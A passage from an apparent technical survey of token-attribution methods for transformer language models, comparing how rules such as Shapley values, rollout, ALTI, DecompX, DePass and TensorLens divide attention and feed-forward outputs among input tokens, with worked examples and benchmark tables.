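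Both results add up to the same output of 1.95, so requiring the parts to add up to the output isn't enough to choose between them. The same was true of the biases in the attention block.

### Other rules for the same neuron

Even without a bias, there are other reasonable ways to divide the neuron's output. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use the tangent to the curve at the operating point. Its slope shows how the output would respond to a small change in the input, but the tangent usually does not pass through the origin, which leaves an intercept that does not belong to any token.

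Another option is the Shapley value, from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the change in the output when that token is added, averaged over every order in which the tokens can be added one at a time. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1.95, and adding it after B raises the output from −0.16 to 0.84. A's Shapley value is the average of the two increases, 1.48.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply a softmax, the same formula that turns query–key products into attention weights. Each token's share of the neuron's output is proportional to the exponential of its part. For parts of 2 and −1, the four rules give:

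| Rule | Token A | Token B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin, or integrated gradients from zero | 1.68 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Tangent line | 2.17 | −1.08 | −0.24 |
| Shapley value | 1.48 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 |

The line through the origin and the tangent can give the same input parts with opposite signs. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative totals, and at a total of −1 its tangent slopes downward. If A contributes −2 and B contributes 1, the line through the origin gives A a negative part (−0.32), while the tangent gives it a positive one (0.17).

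The softmax rule looks hardest to defend in a long text. It can't give a token a share that opposes the neuron's output, so B gets a little positive credit even though its input reduced the total. It also gives credit to tokens that contribute nothing, because the exponential of zero is 1. If one token contributes 2 to a neuron and 121 others contribute zero, the first token gets under 6% of the output despite supplying the whole input.

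In practice the rule may harm the results less than this suggests. Hong and colleagues tested DePass on two tasks with a Llama 2 model. Masking the tokens DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient and attention methods. But none of those other methods splits the model's vectors by token, so the comparison doesn't show whether the softmax helps or the rest of the method succeeds despite it.

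Kobayashi and colleagues compared the Shapley value with integrated gradients on ten short inputs in BERT-tiny, and the two methods gave similar results for how much each component changes the contribution maps. They chose integrated gradients because it is faster. For 15 tokens, it took less than a second, while the Shapley calculation took more than 15 minutes.

Integrated gradients also depends on its starting point. Starting from zero is convenient because $g(0)=0$, so no part of the output is left unassigned, but one could just as well start with the bias present and the tokens absent. In the example with a bias of 1, this would change A's share from 1.95 to 2.23 and B's from −0.98 to −1.11.

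Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, provide some evidence that the starting point matters little for this part of the layer. They applied integrated gradients to BERT-base in two stages, from the layer's input to the attention heads and from the heads to the layer's output. On 1,700 sentences, they measured the average distance between the combined scores and the scores for the whole layer at once. Changing the starting point of the second stage altered this distance by at most 0.001, while different treatments of the attention stage altered it by 0.007 to 0.025. This supports the zero baseline only indirectly, because the second stage assigns scores to heads, not tokens, and individual scores can change while the average distance stays the same.

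### What the network changes

Including the feed-forward network makes GlobEnc's scores a little more faithful. Modarressi and colleagues added DecompX's line to GlobEnc and ran the same masking test as for the biases, where higher is better:

| Dataset | GlobEnc | GlobEnc with the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.307 | 0.326 |
| MNLI | 0.498 | 0.533 |
| QNLI | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| HateXplain | 0.401 | 0.406 |

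The gain is consistent but small next to the 0.627 that the full DecompX method, which also carries vectors across layers, reaches on SST-2.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked more closely at how the feed-forward network affects the contribution maps. They studied eleven masked language models and two small decoder models, GPT-2 and OPT. For each layer, they computed one map just before the feed-forward network and another after each later step. To compare two maps, they ranked all the cells in each and subtracted the rank correlation from 1, so a score of 0 means the order of the cells didn't change.

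On Wikipedia passages, the feed-forward network alone changed the maps by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The changes were largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2.

The feed-forward network tends to strengthen links between tokens that form a larger unit. Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the map before the network from the map after it and examined the 50 pairs that gained most in each layer. Many were pieces of one word, of a compound such as "soap opera", or of a name such as "Marshall Islands". In the third layer of GPT-2, the network increases the contribution of "rather" to "than". How often two words occur together explains little of this, since the correlation between a pair's gain and a standard measure of co-occurrence was only 0.06 to 0.14. One of the researchers sorted the pairs into categories by hand, so the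 exact proportions are less certain than the general pattern.

### Partial cancellation by the surrounding steps

Much of this change does not last. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map before the network with the map after the following skip connection and normalization, the difference was usually much smaller than it had been straight after the network. (For GPT-2, they used the normalization at the start of the next layer.)

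The skip connection weakens the feed-forward network's effect on the maps because, in most layers, the vector it adds back is more than twice as long as the network's output. The difference in length is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the network changes the maps most.

The normalization's learned weights reduce the feed-forward network's effect. The network's output has very large values in a few dimensions, and the normalization tends to have small weights in those same dimensions. In the layers where the network has a large effect, Kobayashi and colleagues correlated the normalization weights with the average size of the network's output across dimensions. They then measured the network's effect again without the 1% of dimensions with the lowest weights, about eight of 768.

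| | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the map from the feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The same, without the 1% of dimensions with the lowest weights | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between normalization weight and size of the network's output | −0.45 to −0.78 | −0.22 to −0.59 |

More than half of the feed-forward network's measured effect in BERT-base, and nearly all of it in GPT-2, depends on about eight dimensions that the normalization then shrinks. The link between weights and output size is weaker in the RoBERTa models, where the ordinary correlation ranges from 0.01 to −0.28. In RoBERTa-large, however, the rank correlation is clearly negative (−0.46 to −0.56).

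Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant processing, in which one component makes a change and the next largely cancels it. The GlobEnc results suggest that some of the apparent change and cancellation may instead come from where the lengths are measured. Both sets of results rely on Euclidean lengths taken just before a normalization that shrinks the largest dimensions, which dominate those lengths. Repeating the experiment with a score less sensitive to large entries, such as ALTI's, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

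The published formulas also have a problem after the feed-forward network. At the second skip connection, they add only token $i$'s own summand, although the skip connection carries the summands of all tokens. The parts would then not add up to the layer's output, and the skip connection would seem to favor the token itself too strongly. This may be only an error in the write-up. If the calculations followed the formulas, it would affect the maps after the skip connection and normalization in BERT, but not the figures for the feed-forward network alone.

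The feed-forward network would still be needed even if the cancellation in the maps were real. The maps show how the vector's length divides among tokens, and the network can change what the vector represents while leaving that division almost unchanged. In the Mistral pruning results cited earlier, removing eight feed-forward layers did far more harm than removing eight attention layers.

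## Combining layers: multiplying scores or carrying vectors forward

Each score so far describes a single layer. Above the first layer, every input vector, including the one on the skip connection, already mixes information from several positions, so a high score for position $j$ may be due to a word elsewhere in the text.

A feature (a direction in the model's vectors) can be active at one word entirely because of other words. Hong and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using a feature that responds to the topic of climate change. In a sentence about climate change and urban planning, the feature was active near the top of the model at the word "environmental", with a strength of 7.47. When they traced this back to the input, "climate", 21 tokens earlier, had contributed 9.44, and "environmental" itself had contributed −0.66.

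### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the network as a graph. Each position in each layer is a node, and each score is the weight of a link between one layer and the next. The weight of a path is the product of its links, and a word's total score is the sum over all paths that lead from it to the output. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes exactly this sum:

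$$R^{\ell} = A^{\ell} A^{\ell-1}\cdots A^{1}.$$

This is rollout. In the original version the links are attention weights, averaged over the heads. If $W$ is a layer's averaged attention matrix and $V$ holds the vectors, then attention with a skip connection computes roughly $WV + V = (W+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row sum to one again, so

$$A = \tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 I.$$

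Take a text of three tokens and suppose that in layer 1 the averaged attention is

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

In layer 2, position 1 gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.8 to position 2 and none to position 3. With the skip connection, its row becomes $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. Multiplying this row by $A^1$ gives

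$$(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0)\,A^1 = (0.52,\ 0.30,\ 0.18).$$

Token 3 gets 0.18 of the final score, although position 1 gives no weight to position 3 in layer 2. Of this, 0.12 comes through position 2, whose vector included some of token 3 after layer 1, and 0.06 comes through position 1's own vector.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the raw attention and rollout scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer alone had a correlation of 0.69, so on this task rollout mostly made up for the weaker correlation of raw attention in late layers. On DistilBERT with movie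 reviews, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

They also proposed a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that can flow from an output back to each word. Its scores agreed with gradients slightly better than rollout's did (0.61 against 0.54 in the last layer of the verb model) and agreed with word replacement about equally well. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and later methods for combining scores have mostly used rollout.

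### Replacing the fixed half

The weakest part of the original recipe is the assumption that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally. Under that assumption, the path that uses only the skip connections would carry $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1/4,096, of the total over 12 layers. At the average mixing ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, that path would carry about 8%. If each layer in the three-token example kept 80% of a vector through the skip connection instead of 50%, the result would be $(0.78, 0.17, 0.05)$, and token 3's share would fall from 18% to 5%.

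GlobEnc and ALTI don't need the assumption. They add the skip connection's vector to the token's own summand before scoring it, so its measured size determines the diagonal of the matrix. For attention weights, which contain no such vector, Modarressi and colleagues built a hybrid in the GlobEnc study. They removed each position's attention to itself, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and then weighted the two parts by the measured mixing ratio $r_i$:

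$$\text{row}_i = r_i\,(\text{attention to other positions}) + (1-r_i)\,(\text{own position}).$$

This version raised the correlation for attention weights on SST-2 from −0.24 to 0.19, so measuring the skip connection helps even when the rest of the score is crude.

The methods also differ in how they scale the rows before multiplying:

| Method | Row scaling |
|---|---|
| Original rollout | rows sum to one, because attention weights do |
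| ALTI | each row divided by its total |
| GlobEnc | lengths multiplied as they are; rows rescaled only in the variant with a fixed skip connection |

Rescaling the rows below the last one can change the ranking of the words, although rescaling the last row can't. If position $k$'s row in layer 1 sums to 3 and the other rows sum to 1, every path through $k$ counts three times as much. There is little reason to want this, because the score that layer 2 gives to $k$ already depends on the length of $k$'s vector, so an unscaled row counts some of that length twice. Layer normalization limits the problem by keeping the output vectors at fairly similar lengths, but the row totals also rise when summands cancel. Dividing each row by its total, as Ferrando and colleagues do in ALTI, is safer.

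Combining layers helps a good deal in practice. These are GlobEnc's rank correlations with gradient times input on SST-2, for the classification token's row:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That layer alone | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Rollout up to that layer | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first half of the model. Modarressi and colleagues take this to mean that BERT identifies the decisive words early and only adjusts their ranking afterwards.

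That may be right, but rollout would tend to flatten out anyway. When the rows sum to one, each row of the new product is a weighted average of the old product's rows. Averaging makes the rows more alike, and once they are identical, no later layer can change them. The GlobEnc maps are consistent with this, since by the last layer the other tokens' rows give more weight to the same sentiment words as the classification token's row. Shuffling the late layers' matrices and checking whether the curve still flattens could separate the two explanations.

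### Cancellation and selection between layers

Rollout multiplies numbers that are never negative, so contributions along different paths cannot cancel. Suppose a token reaches the output by two paths, one carrying the vector $u$ and the other $-u$. The vectors cancel, so the token adds nothing to the output. Rollout gives each path a positive score and adds the scores, so the token may rank among the most important in the text. In the three-token example, token 3's score of 0.18 is the sum of 0.12 and 0.06. If these were the lengths of two vectors pointing in opposite directions, the token's contribution would have a length of 0.06.

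ALTI's use of direction doesn't solve this, because it compares each summand only with the output of the same layer. Both paths can score well in every layer they pass through, and their opposition appears only when one follows the same word along both paths and adds the resulting vectors.

Multiplying scores can also lose information when no contributions have opposite signs, because it assumes that the next layer passes on every word's contribution to a position's vector in the same proportion. But an attention head passes on some directions of a vector and drops others. Suppose position 2's vector is $(3,1)$, where word A supplied $(3,0)$ and word B supplied $(0,1)$. Measured by length, A supplied 75% of it and B supplied 25%. If a head in the next layer passes on only the second entry, everything it sends comes from B, but rollout still gives A 75% of the credit for that path.

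This could easily happen in a trained model. Different heads specialize in different information, which they can do only by reading different parts of the same vector. A single number per pair of positions can't represent which parts each head reads.

### DecompX: one vector for every word at every position

DecompX (Modarressi and colleagues) avoids both problems by passing the vectors themselves through the next layer. Here $v^{\ell}_{i,k}$ is the part of position $i$'s vector, after $\ell$ layers, that comes from input token $k$. At the start each position holds only its own token, so $v^0_{i,i} = x_i$ and all the other parts are zero.

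In each layer, the formula for attention takes in the parts from the layer below in place of whole vectors. Leaving out the biases,

$$a_{i,k} = \sum_j\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\; v^{\ell-1}_{j,k}\, W_V^h W_O^h .$$

The sum over $j$ covers the positions through which token $k$'s information can travel, so opposing contributions cancel, as they do in the model. The skip connection then adds $v^{\ell-1}_{i,k}$ to $a_{i,k}$ for every token $k$. This keeps the skip vector divided among the input tokens, whereas the single-layer methods attribute all of it to token $i$.

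Layer normalization, the feed-forward network and the biases follow the rules from the earlier sections. After every layer the parts still add up to the vector that the model computes:

$$x^{\ell}_i = \sum_k v^{\ell}_{i,k}.$$

In the example with words A and B, the parts $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ enter the head separately. The head turns them into $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so B gets all the credit.

The last step takes the parts of the classification token's final vector through the classifier. BERT's classifier has one layer with a nonlinear function (tanh), which DecompX can split like a feed-forward neuron because tanh passes through the origin, and one linear layer. The score for class $c$ before it becomes a probability is then a sum of signed numbers,

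$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k s_{c,k},$$

and $s_{c,k}$ is how much token $k$ raised or lowered it. There is no need to take a length or a distance at all. Ferrando and colleagues list the lack of such a step as a limitation of ALTI, which stops at the final vector and so gives the same scores whichever class one asks about.

DecompX's advantage may come partly from carrying vectors forward and partly from including the classifier. The study's fairest comparison for separating the two is between DecompX without the classifier step, which carries vectors and takes their lengths only at the end, and GlobEnc with the feed-forward network included, which uses rollout. In the masking test, DecompX without the classifier did better on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain but worse on SST-2, where it scored 0.288 against GlobEnc's 0.326. The full DecompX method scored 0.627 on SST-2.

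On SST-2, the entire improvement over rollout comes from the classifier step, probably because this step accounts for the sign of each word's contribution. In a mostly positive review, a strongly negative word may have a long vector, but masking it raises the probability of "positive". Only the classifier step can put such a word at the bottom of the ranking. Carrying vectors forward makes this step possible, since rollout produces no vectors to feed into the classifier, but it isn't reliably better than rollout on its own.

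DecompX needs much more memory than rollout because it stores a whole vector for each pair of positions instead of one number. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, the longest the model accepts, that is about 200 million numbers per layer, or 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, and four times as much inside the feed-forward network. A program can discard each layer's parts once it has computed the next. A current decoder with 4,096-number vectors would need about 262 billion numbers per layer for a text of 8,000 tokens. Half of these are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones, but the rest would still take up roughly 260 gigabytes at two bytes each. Modarressi and colleagues did not test GPT-2 and T5 because they lacked the computing resources.

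### DePass

DecompX works because it fixes the attention weights, standard deviations and neuron slopes at their values from the model's normal run. The rest of the network is then linear, apart from the way AbsDot shares out biases, so applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the outputs. Two later methods build directly on this idea.

DePass, by Hong and colleagues, applies it to decoder models and to more kinds of parts. The parts can be input tokens, as in DecompX. One can also start in the middle of the network and split a vector by attention head, by feed-forward neuron, or into the piece that lies in a chosen set of directions and the remainder. Each part then goes through the remaining layers separately. At the end, its dot product with a candidate word's output vector gives its contribution to that word's score.

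In one example, the prompt is "The capital of France is". The two largest contributions to the score of "Paris" are 8.94 from "capital" and 5.06 from "France", even though "France" is the word that determines the answer. However, "capital" also contributes 6.00 to the score of an alternative continuation, "known", while "France" contributes only 1.80. Because the contributions add up to each word's score, subtracting them shows how much each token favors "Paris" over "known". "France" favors it by 3.26 and "capital" by 2.94.

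Hong and colleagues also ran an experiment that depends on the difference between positions and words. They gave models a false statement followed by a question on the same subject, and trained simple classifiers to recognize untruthful content from the vectors inside the model. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions that such classifiers flag. DePass splits the flagged vectors by input token and masks the same number of tokens, choosing those that contributed most to the untruthful signal. These are the percentages of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts:

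| Model | No false statement | False statement | Flagged positions masked (TACS) | Source tokens masked (DePass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

DePass was ahead in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This is good evidence that tracing vectors back to the input finds something that the positions alone don't show. The comparison didn't include rollout, so it doesn't show whether vectors are better than rollout for this purpose.

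Every step of DePass is linear except its rule for feed-forward neurons, which is a softmax over the parts. Hong and colleagues compared this rule with two linear ones on factual prompts in Llama-2-7B, keeping everything else the same. Masking the top-ranked tenth of tokens changed the probability of the right answer by 81% with the softmax, and by 65% and 59% with the linear rules. The softmax also did better in the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked tokens. Its odd treatment of individual neurons therefore seems to have improved the ranking on this task.

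The softmax rule in DePass has a drawback when a word consists of several tokens. With a linear rule, the score for a whole word is exactly the sum of the scores for its pieces. In one of the prompts, DePass gives the two pieces of "Catalonia" 6.16 and 1.27, which add up to 7.43, but the score is 6.38 when it treats "Catalonia" as a single part from the start. For the three pieces of the surname "Darrieux", the sum is 6.05 and the single score is 4.12. At each neuron, the softmax gives a share to every part, so splitting a word into more pieces tends to increase its total. The contributions still add up to the model's output, but a word's score depends on how the text is divided.

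Memory limits DePass too. Hong and colleagues note that a fine-grained analysis has to process the parts one group at a time, which takes longer. They still ran the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. Scoring the 11,008 neurons of one Llama-2-7B layer took 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for switching the neurons off one at a time.

### TensorLens

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write the whole frozen network as a single linear function. For a post-norm layer with its biases left out, the function is

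$$\mathcal{T} = \mathcal{L}_2\,(\mathcal{M} + \mathcal{I})\,\mathcal{L}_1\,(\mathcal{A} + \mathcal{I}),$$

to be read from right to left: attention $\mathcal{A}$ plus the skip connection $\mathcal{I}$, the first normalization, the feed-forward network $\mathcal{M}$ plus its skip connection, and the second normalization. Multiplying the functions of all the layers gives the function for the model. The result has a $d\times d$ matrix $\mathcal{T}_{i,j}$ for each pair of positions, and the output at position $i$ is $\sum_j \mathcal{T}_{i,j}\,x_j$.

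This looks like rollout, except that each entry of the table is a matrix instead of a number, so nothing is lost when the tables are multiplied. It is also close to DecompX, because Atad and colleagues likewise divide each neuron's output by its input to get a slope. Apart from the biases, $\mathcal{T}_{i,j}\,x_j$ is therefore the same vector that DecompX would carry from token $j$ to position $i$. DecompX keeps only this product with one input, while TensorLens keeps the matrix itself.

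Keeping the matrices takes far more room. These are the sizes for a 128-token text in BERT-base:

| What is stored | Numbers |
|---|---|
| One score per pair (rollout) | 16,384 |
| One vector per pair (DecompX) | 12.6 million |
| One matrix per input token, for a single output position | 75 million |
| One matrix per pair (the full TensorLens function) | 9.7 billion |

In their experiments, Atad and colleagues compute only the matrices for a single output position. They run the model with its attention weights, slopes and variances fixed at their stored values. This makes the model linear, so its derivatives are exactly the matrices they need. Even so, they limited themselves to models of about a billion parameters.

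The same trick can greatly reduce the computation needed for signed contributions. Finding the contributions to just one class or word requires only the derivative of its score, which a single backward pass through the frozen network provides for all tokens at once. The contribution of token $j$ is the dot product of this derivative with $x_j$. In the example, this takes 128 × 768 numbers, fewer than 100,000. The trick works for any linear rule, but not for DePass's softmax.

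To rank tokens, Atad and colleagues reduced each matrix to a number, either its norm or the dot product of $\mathcal{T}_{i,j}\,x_j$ with the model's final vector at position $i$. They then masked up to 30% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the final vector moved. On movie reviews with BERT, the dot product scored 0.158 and the norm 0.101, while every version of rollout or plain averaging over layers stayed below 0.09. The order was the same for DeiT, an image model, where the dot product scored 0.82, the norm 0.66 and the other methods less than 0.6.

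Most of the gain in BERT therefore comes from the dot product, which accounts for direction and the actual input, and less from having the full function. The rollout versions in the comparison use attention weights or vector lengths. The comparison left out ALTI, which also considers direction, and DecompX, so how much better the method is than the best earlier ones is unknown.

Results for newer models are mixed. The numbers below again measure how far the final vector moves, and higher is better. They are comparable only within a row because the models' vectors differ in size.

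| Model | Task | TensorLens, dot product | Best rollout | Best average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | sentiment | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M | sentiment | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | next word | 3.603 | 0.306 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M | next word | 0.223 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | next word | 0.887 | 0.079 | 0.934 |

For predicting the next word, averaging the layers' scores does as well as the full function, even though averaging traces nothing back through the layers. Atad and colleagues suggest that these predictions depend mostly on nearby words, which would make the test uninformative. The table supports this explanation, because TensorLens is clearly ahead on Gemma 3, which is also a decoder, when the task requires the whole review.

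Rollout does very badly on the same three models, for a reason Abnar and Zuidema had foreseen. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. Its row is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ in every layer, so any score that reaches it stays there. Suppose every other position gives half of its attention to the first token, as often happens with attention sinks. With the fixed skip connection, a quarter of the remaining score then moves to the first token in each layer, and after 16 layers only 1% is left for all the other tokens. The ranking therefore favors early tokens even when the prediction depends on recent ones. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a decoder.

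Because TensorLens keeps matrices, one can also apply them to a different word. Atad and colleagues tested this on relations such as occupation and workplace ("teacher" and "school"). They averaged the function over three examples of a relation in Pythia-1B, applied it to new subjects, and checked how often the result matched the model's own answer. On most relations it matched more often than an earlier method based on ordinary derivatives, although that method was designed for vectors from the middle of the network and was applied here to the input. On some relations, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods performed close to chance.

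The frozen function is not guaranteed in general to work for a new input. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on its error, but the bound is only the size of the predicted change plus the size of the actual change, so it would hold even if the two went in opposite directions. The function is exact for the text it came from, but its slope differs from the model's. For example, a GELU neuron with an input of 1 has a frozen slope of 0.84, while its true slope is 1.08. Raising the input by 0.1 adds 0.109 to the output, but the frozen function predicts an increase of 0.084.

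## Decoder models and contributions to a predicted word

Most of the derivations so far follow BERT's post-norm layout. Current language models are mostly pre-norm decoders, whose attention blocks split a little differently. Decoders use the final vector at the last position to predict the next word, so one can score each token by how much its vector raises or lowers that word's logit, instead of by the vector's length or closeness to the block's output.

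### The split in a pre-norm block

A pre-norm block normalizes each input vector before attention reads it, and the skip connection adds the original $x_i$ to the result:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_j\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\left(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)W_V^h + b_V^h\right)W_O^h + b_O .$$

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapt the 2021 derivation to this layout. The normalization now acts on one token's vector at a time, so there is no sum to distribute it over. With the matrices $C$ and $\Gamma$ from the post-norm derivation, which subtract the mean and apply the learned weights, it becomes $\mathrm{LN}(x_j) = x_j C\,\Gamma / s(x_j) + \beta$. Leaving the biases aside, the heads together take this vector from token $j$:

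$$a_{i,j} = \frac{1}{s(x_j)}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_j\, C\,\Gamma\, W_V^h W_O^h .$$

Token $i$'s own summand is again its attention vector plus the skip vector, $T_{i,i} = a_{i,i} + x_i$. The two layouts compare as follows:

| | Post-norm block | Pre-norm block |
|---|---|---|
| Another token's summand | $\frac{1}{s(y)}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h C\,\Gamma$ | $\frac{1}{s(x_j)}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, x_j C\,\Gamma\, W_V^h W_O^h$ |
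| Skip vector's part | $\frac{1}{s(y)}\,x_i C\,\Gamma$ | $x_i$ |
| Divisor | one for the whole row, from the sum $y$ | one per source token, from its own vector |
| Output bias | centered, divided and scaled | $b_O$, unchanged |
| Normalization bias | $\beta$, added at the end | $\beta$, after the value and output matrices |

In the pre-norm block, each token's layer normalization divisor depends only on that token's vector. Doubling $x_j$ therefore has almost no effect on its key and value vectors, because the normalization undoes the doubling before the heads compute them. In a post-norm block, doubling $x_j$ would double its value vector, apart from the bias.

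Ferrando and colleagues keep $\beta$ and the value bias, weighted by attention, inside each token's term. One can also move these biases into a single constant vector, as in BERT.

### RMSNorm and grouped-query attention

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square instead of its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

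It doesn't subtract the mean and has no bias, so $C$ and $\beta$ drop out of the formulas.

Many of these models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. If 32 heads share eight sets, for example, each set serves four heads. Write $\kappa(h)$ for the set that head $h$ uses. The vector from token $j$ is then

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x_j)}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_j\,\Gamma\, W_V^{\kappa(h)} W_O^h .$$

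Heads in a group share the same value vector for each token, but each head has its own queries, and so its own attention weights, and its own slice of the output projection. The heads can therefore produce different vectors from the same token.

In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) use this form for models with Qwen decoders. They point out that rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens are, affect only the attention weights. The split takes those weights as given, so it needs no extra term for the embeddings. Sliding windows need no extra term either, because they only set some weights to zero.

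Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers. *Sightline* (2026) notes that state-space layers also move information between positions. Splitting only the attention layers' output would miss what the state-space layers move.

### The growing skip vector

A post-norm layer normalizes its output vectors, which keeps their lengths fairly similar. A pre-norm layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the sum can become much longer than the vector any single block adds.

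The worked example shows how this affects length-based scores. If its three attention vectors came from a pre-norm block, the summands would be the vectors from before the normalization, $(2, 1.5, -2, -1.5)$, $(2, 1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$, and the context-mixing ratio would be 37.5%. If $x_1$ were then made ten times as long, its normalized version would stay the same, and so would the queries, keys, values and attention vectors, but the ratio would fall to 6%.

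The lower figure is correct, because the next normalization will divide by a larger number, making the attention output a smaller part of what the following component receives. But a low score in a decoder may be due more to the length of the old vector than to what the heads did.

In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found an extreme case in the first period of a text. Attention and the feed-forward network contribute close to nothing at that position in all but the first and last few layers, so the skip connection passes the vector on almost unchanged. Later tokens attend to the position much as they attend to the start-of-text token. A position can therefore take in almost nothing even while other tokens attend to it heavily.

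The scores also depend on whether the analysis stops before or after the next normalization. In the original example, including a layer normalization lowers the ratio from 37.5% to 17%, because the combined contribution of tokens 2 and 3 is mostly a constant, which subtracting the mean removes. An RMSNorm with equal weights would leave the ratio at 37.5%.

This choice matters a lot in GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how much each step reorders the cells of the contribution maps. The normalization just before the feed-forward network changed the order by an average of 0.38 per layer, compared with 0.15 for the network itself.

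Measuring a summand's length after the normalization seems preferable, since every component of a pre-norm model receives the running vector in normalized form. A length measured earlier includes parts that no component receives. However, the feed-forward network and the next layer's attention have separate normalizations with different learned weights, so the same summand can be long in one component's input and short in another's.

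### ALTI-Logit: projecting onto the predicted word

Ferrando and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by measuring each vector against the word the model predicts. A decoder has an output vector $U_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary (strictly, every token). The dot product of $U_w$ with the final vector at the last position $t$ is the word's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities.

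In a pre-norm model, the final vector is simply the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Write $o^\ell_t$ for the output of the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$. Leaving out the biases, the logit is

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^0_t\cdot U_w + \sum_\ell\sum_j a^\ell_{t,j}\cdot U_w + \sum_\ell o^\ell_t\cdot U_w .$$

Each $a^\ell_{t,j}\cdot U_w$ is the signed amount that attention in layer $\ell$ adds to the logit from position $j$. The skip vector no longer appears, because the sum counts each addition once, in the layer that made it. Only the starting vector $x^0_t$ remains as a separate term.

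This formula also leaves out the final normalization, and published versions treat that step differently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores it as well, while *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applies it to each part and calls the result approximate. Cascone and colleagues show that no approximation is necessary with RMSNorm. Once the divisor is fixed at its value from the model's run, one can replace $U_w$ by

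$$\frac{\gamma_f\odot U_w}{\mathrm{rms}(x^L_t)},$$

where $\gamma_f$ holds the final normalization's learned weights and $x^L_t$ is the final vector. The divisor scales every contribution equally, so omitting it can't change the ranking of the tokens. Omitting $\gamma_f$ can.

The vectors that attention reads are already mixtures, so Ferrando and colleagues divide each contribution among the input tokens, using ALTI matrices (which score summands by closeness to the output) multiplied by rollout. If $R^{\ell-1}_{j,s}$ is input token $s$'s share of position $j$ after the layers below layer $\ell$, then token $s$ receives

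$$\sum_\ell\sum_j \left(a^\ell_{t,j}\cdot U_w\right) R^{\ell-1}_{j,s}.$$

In the paper's example, a model is predicting "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, the second position adds 10 to the logit for "time" and the third adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the second position's vector and a quarter of the third's, so its contribution is $10\times\tfrac12 + 4\times\tfrac14 = 6$.

This is the ALTI-Logit method. A simpler version, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, omits the matrices and assigns the contribution that comes through attention from each position to that same position.

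The tracing step assumes, as rollout does, that a position's contribution divides among the input words in the same proportions as its vector. The shares are also never negative, so at any one position every word receives credit of the same sign.

### Contrasting two words

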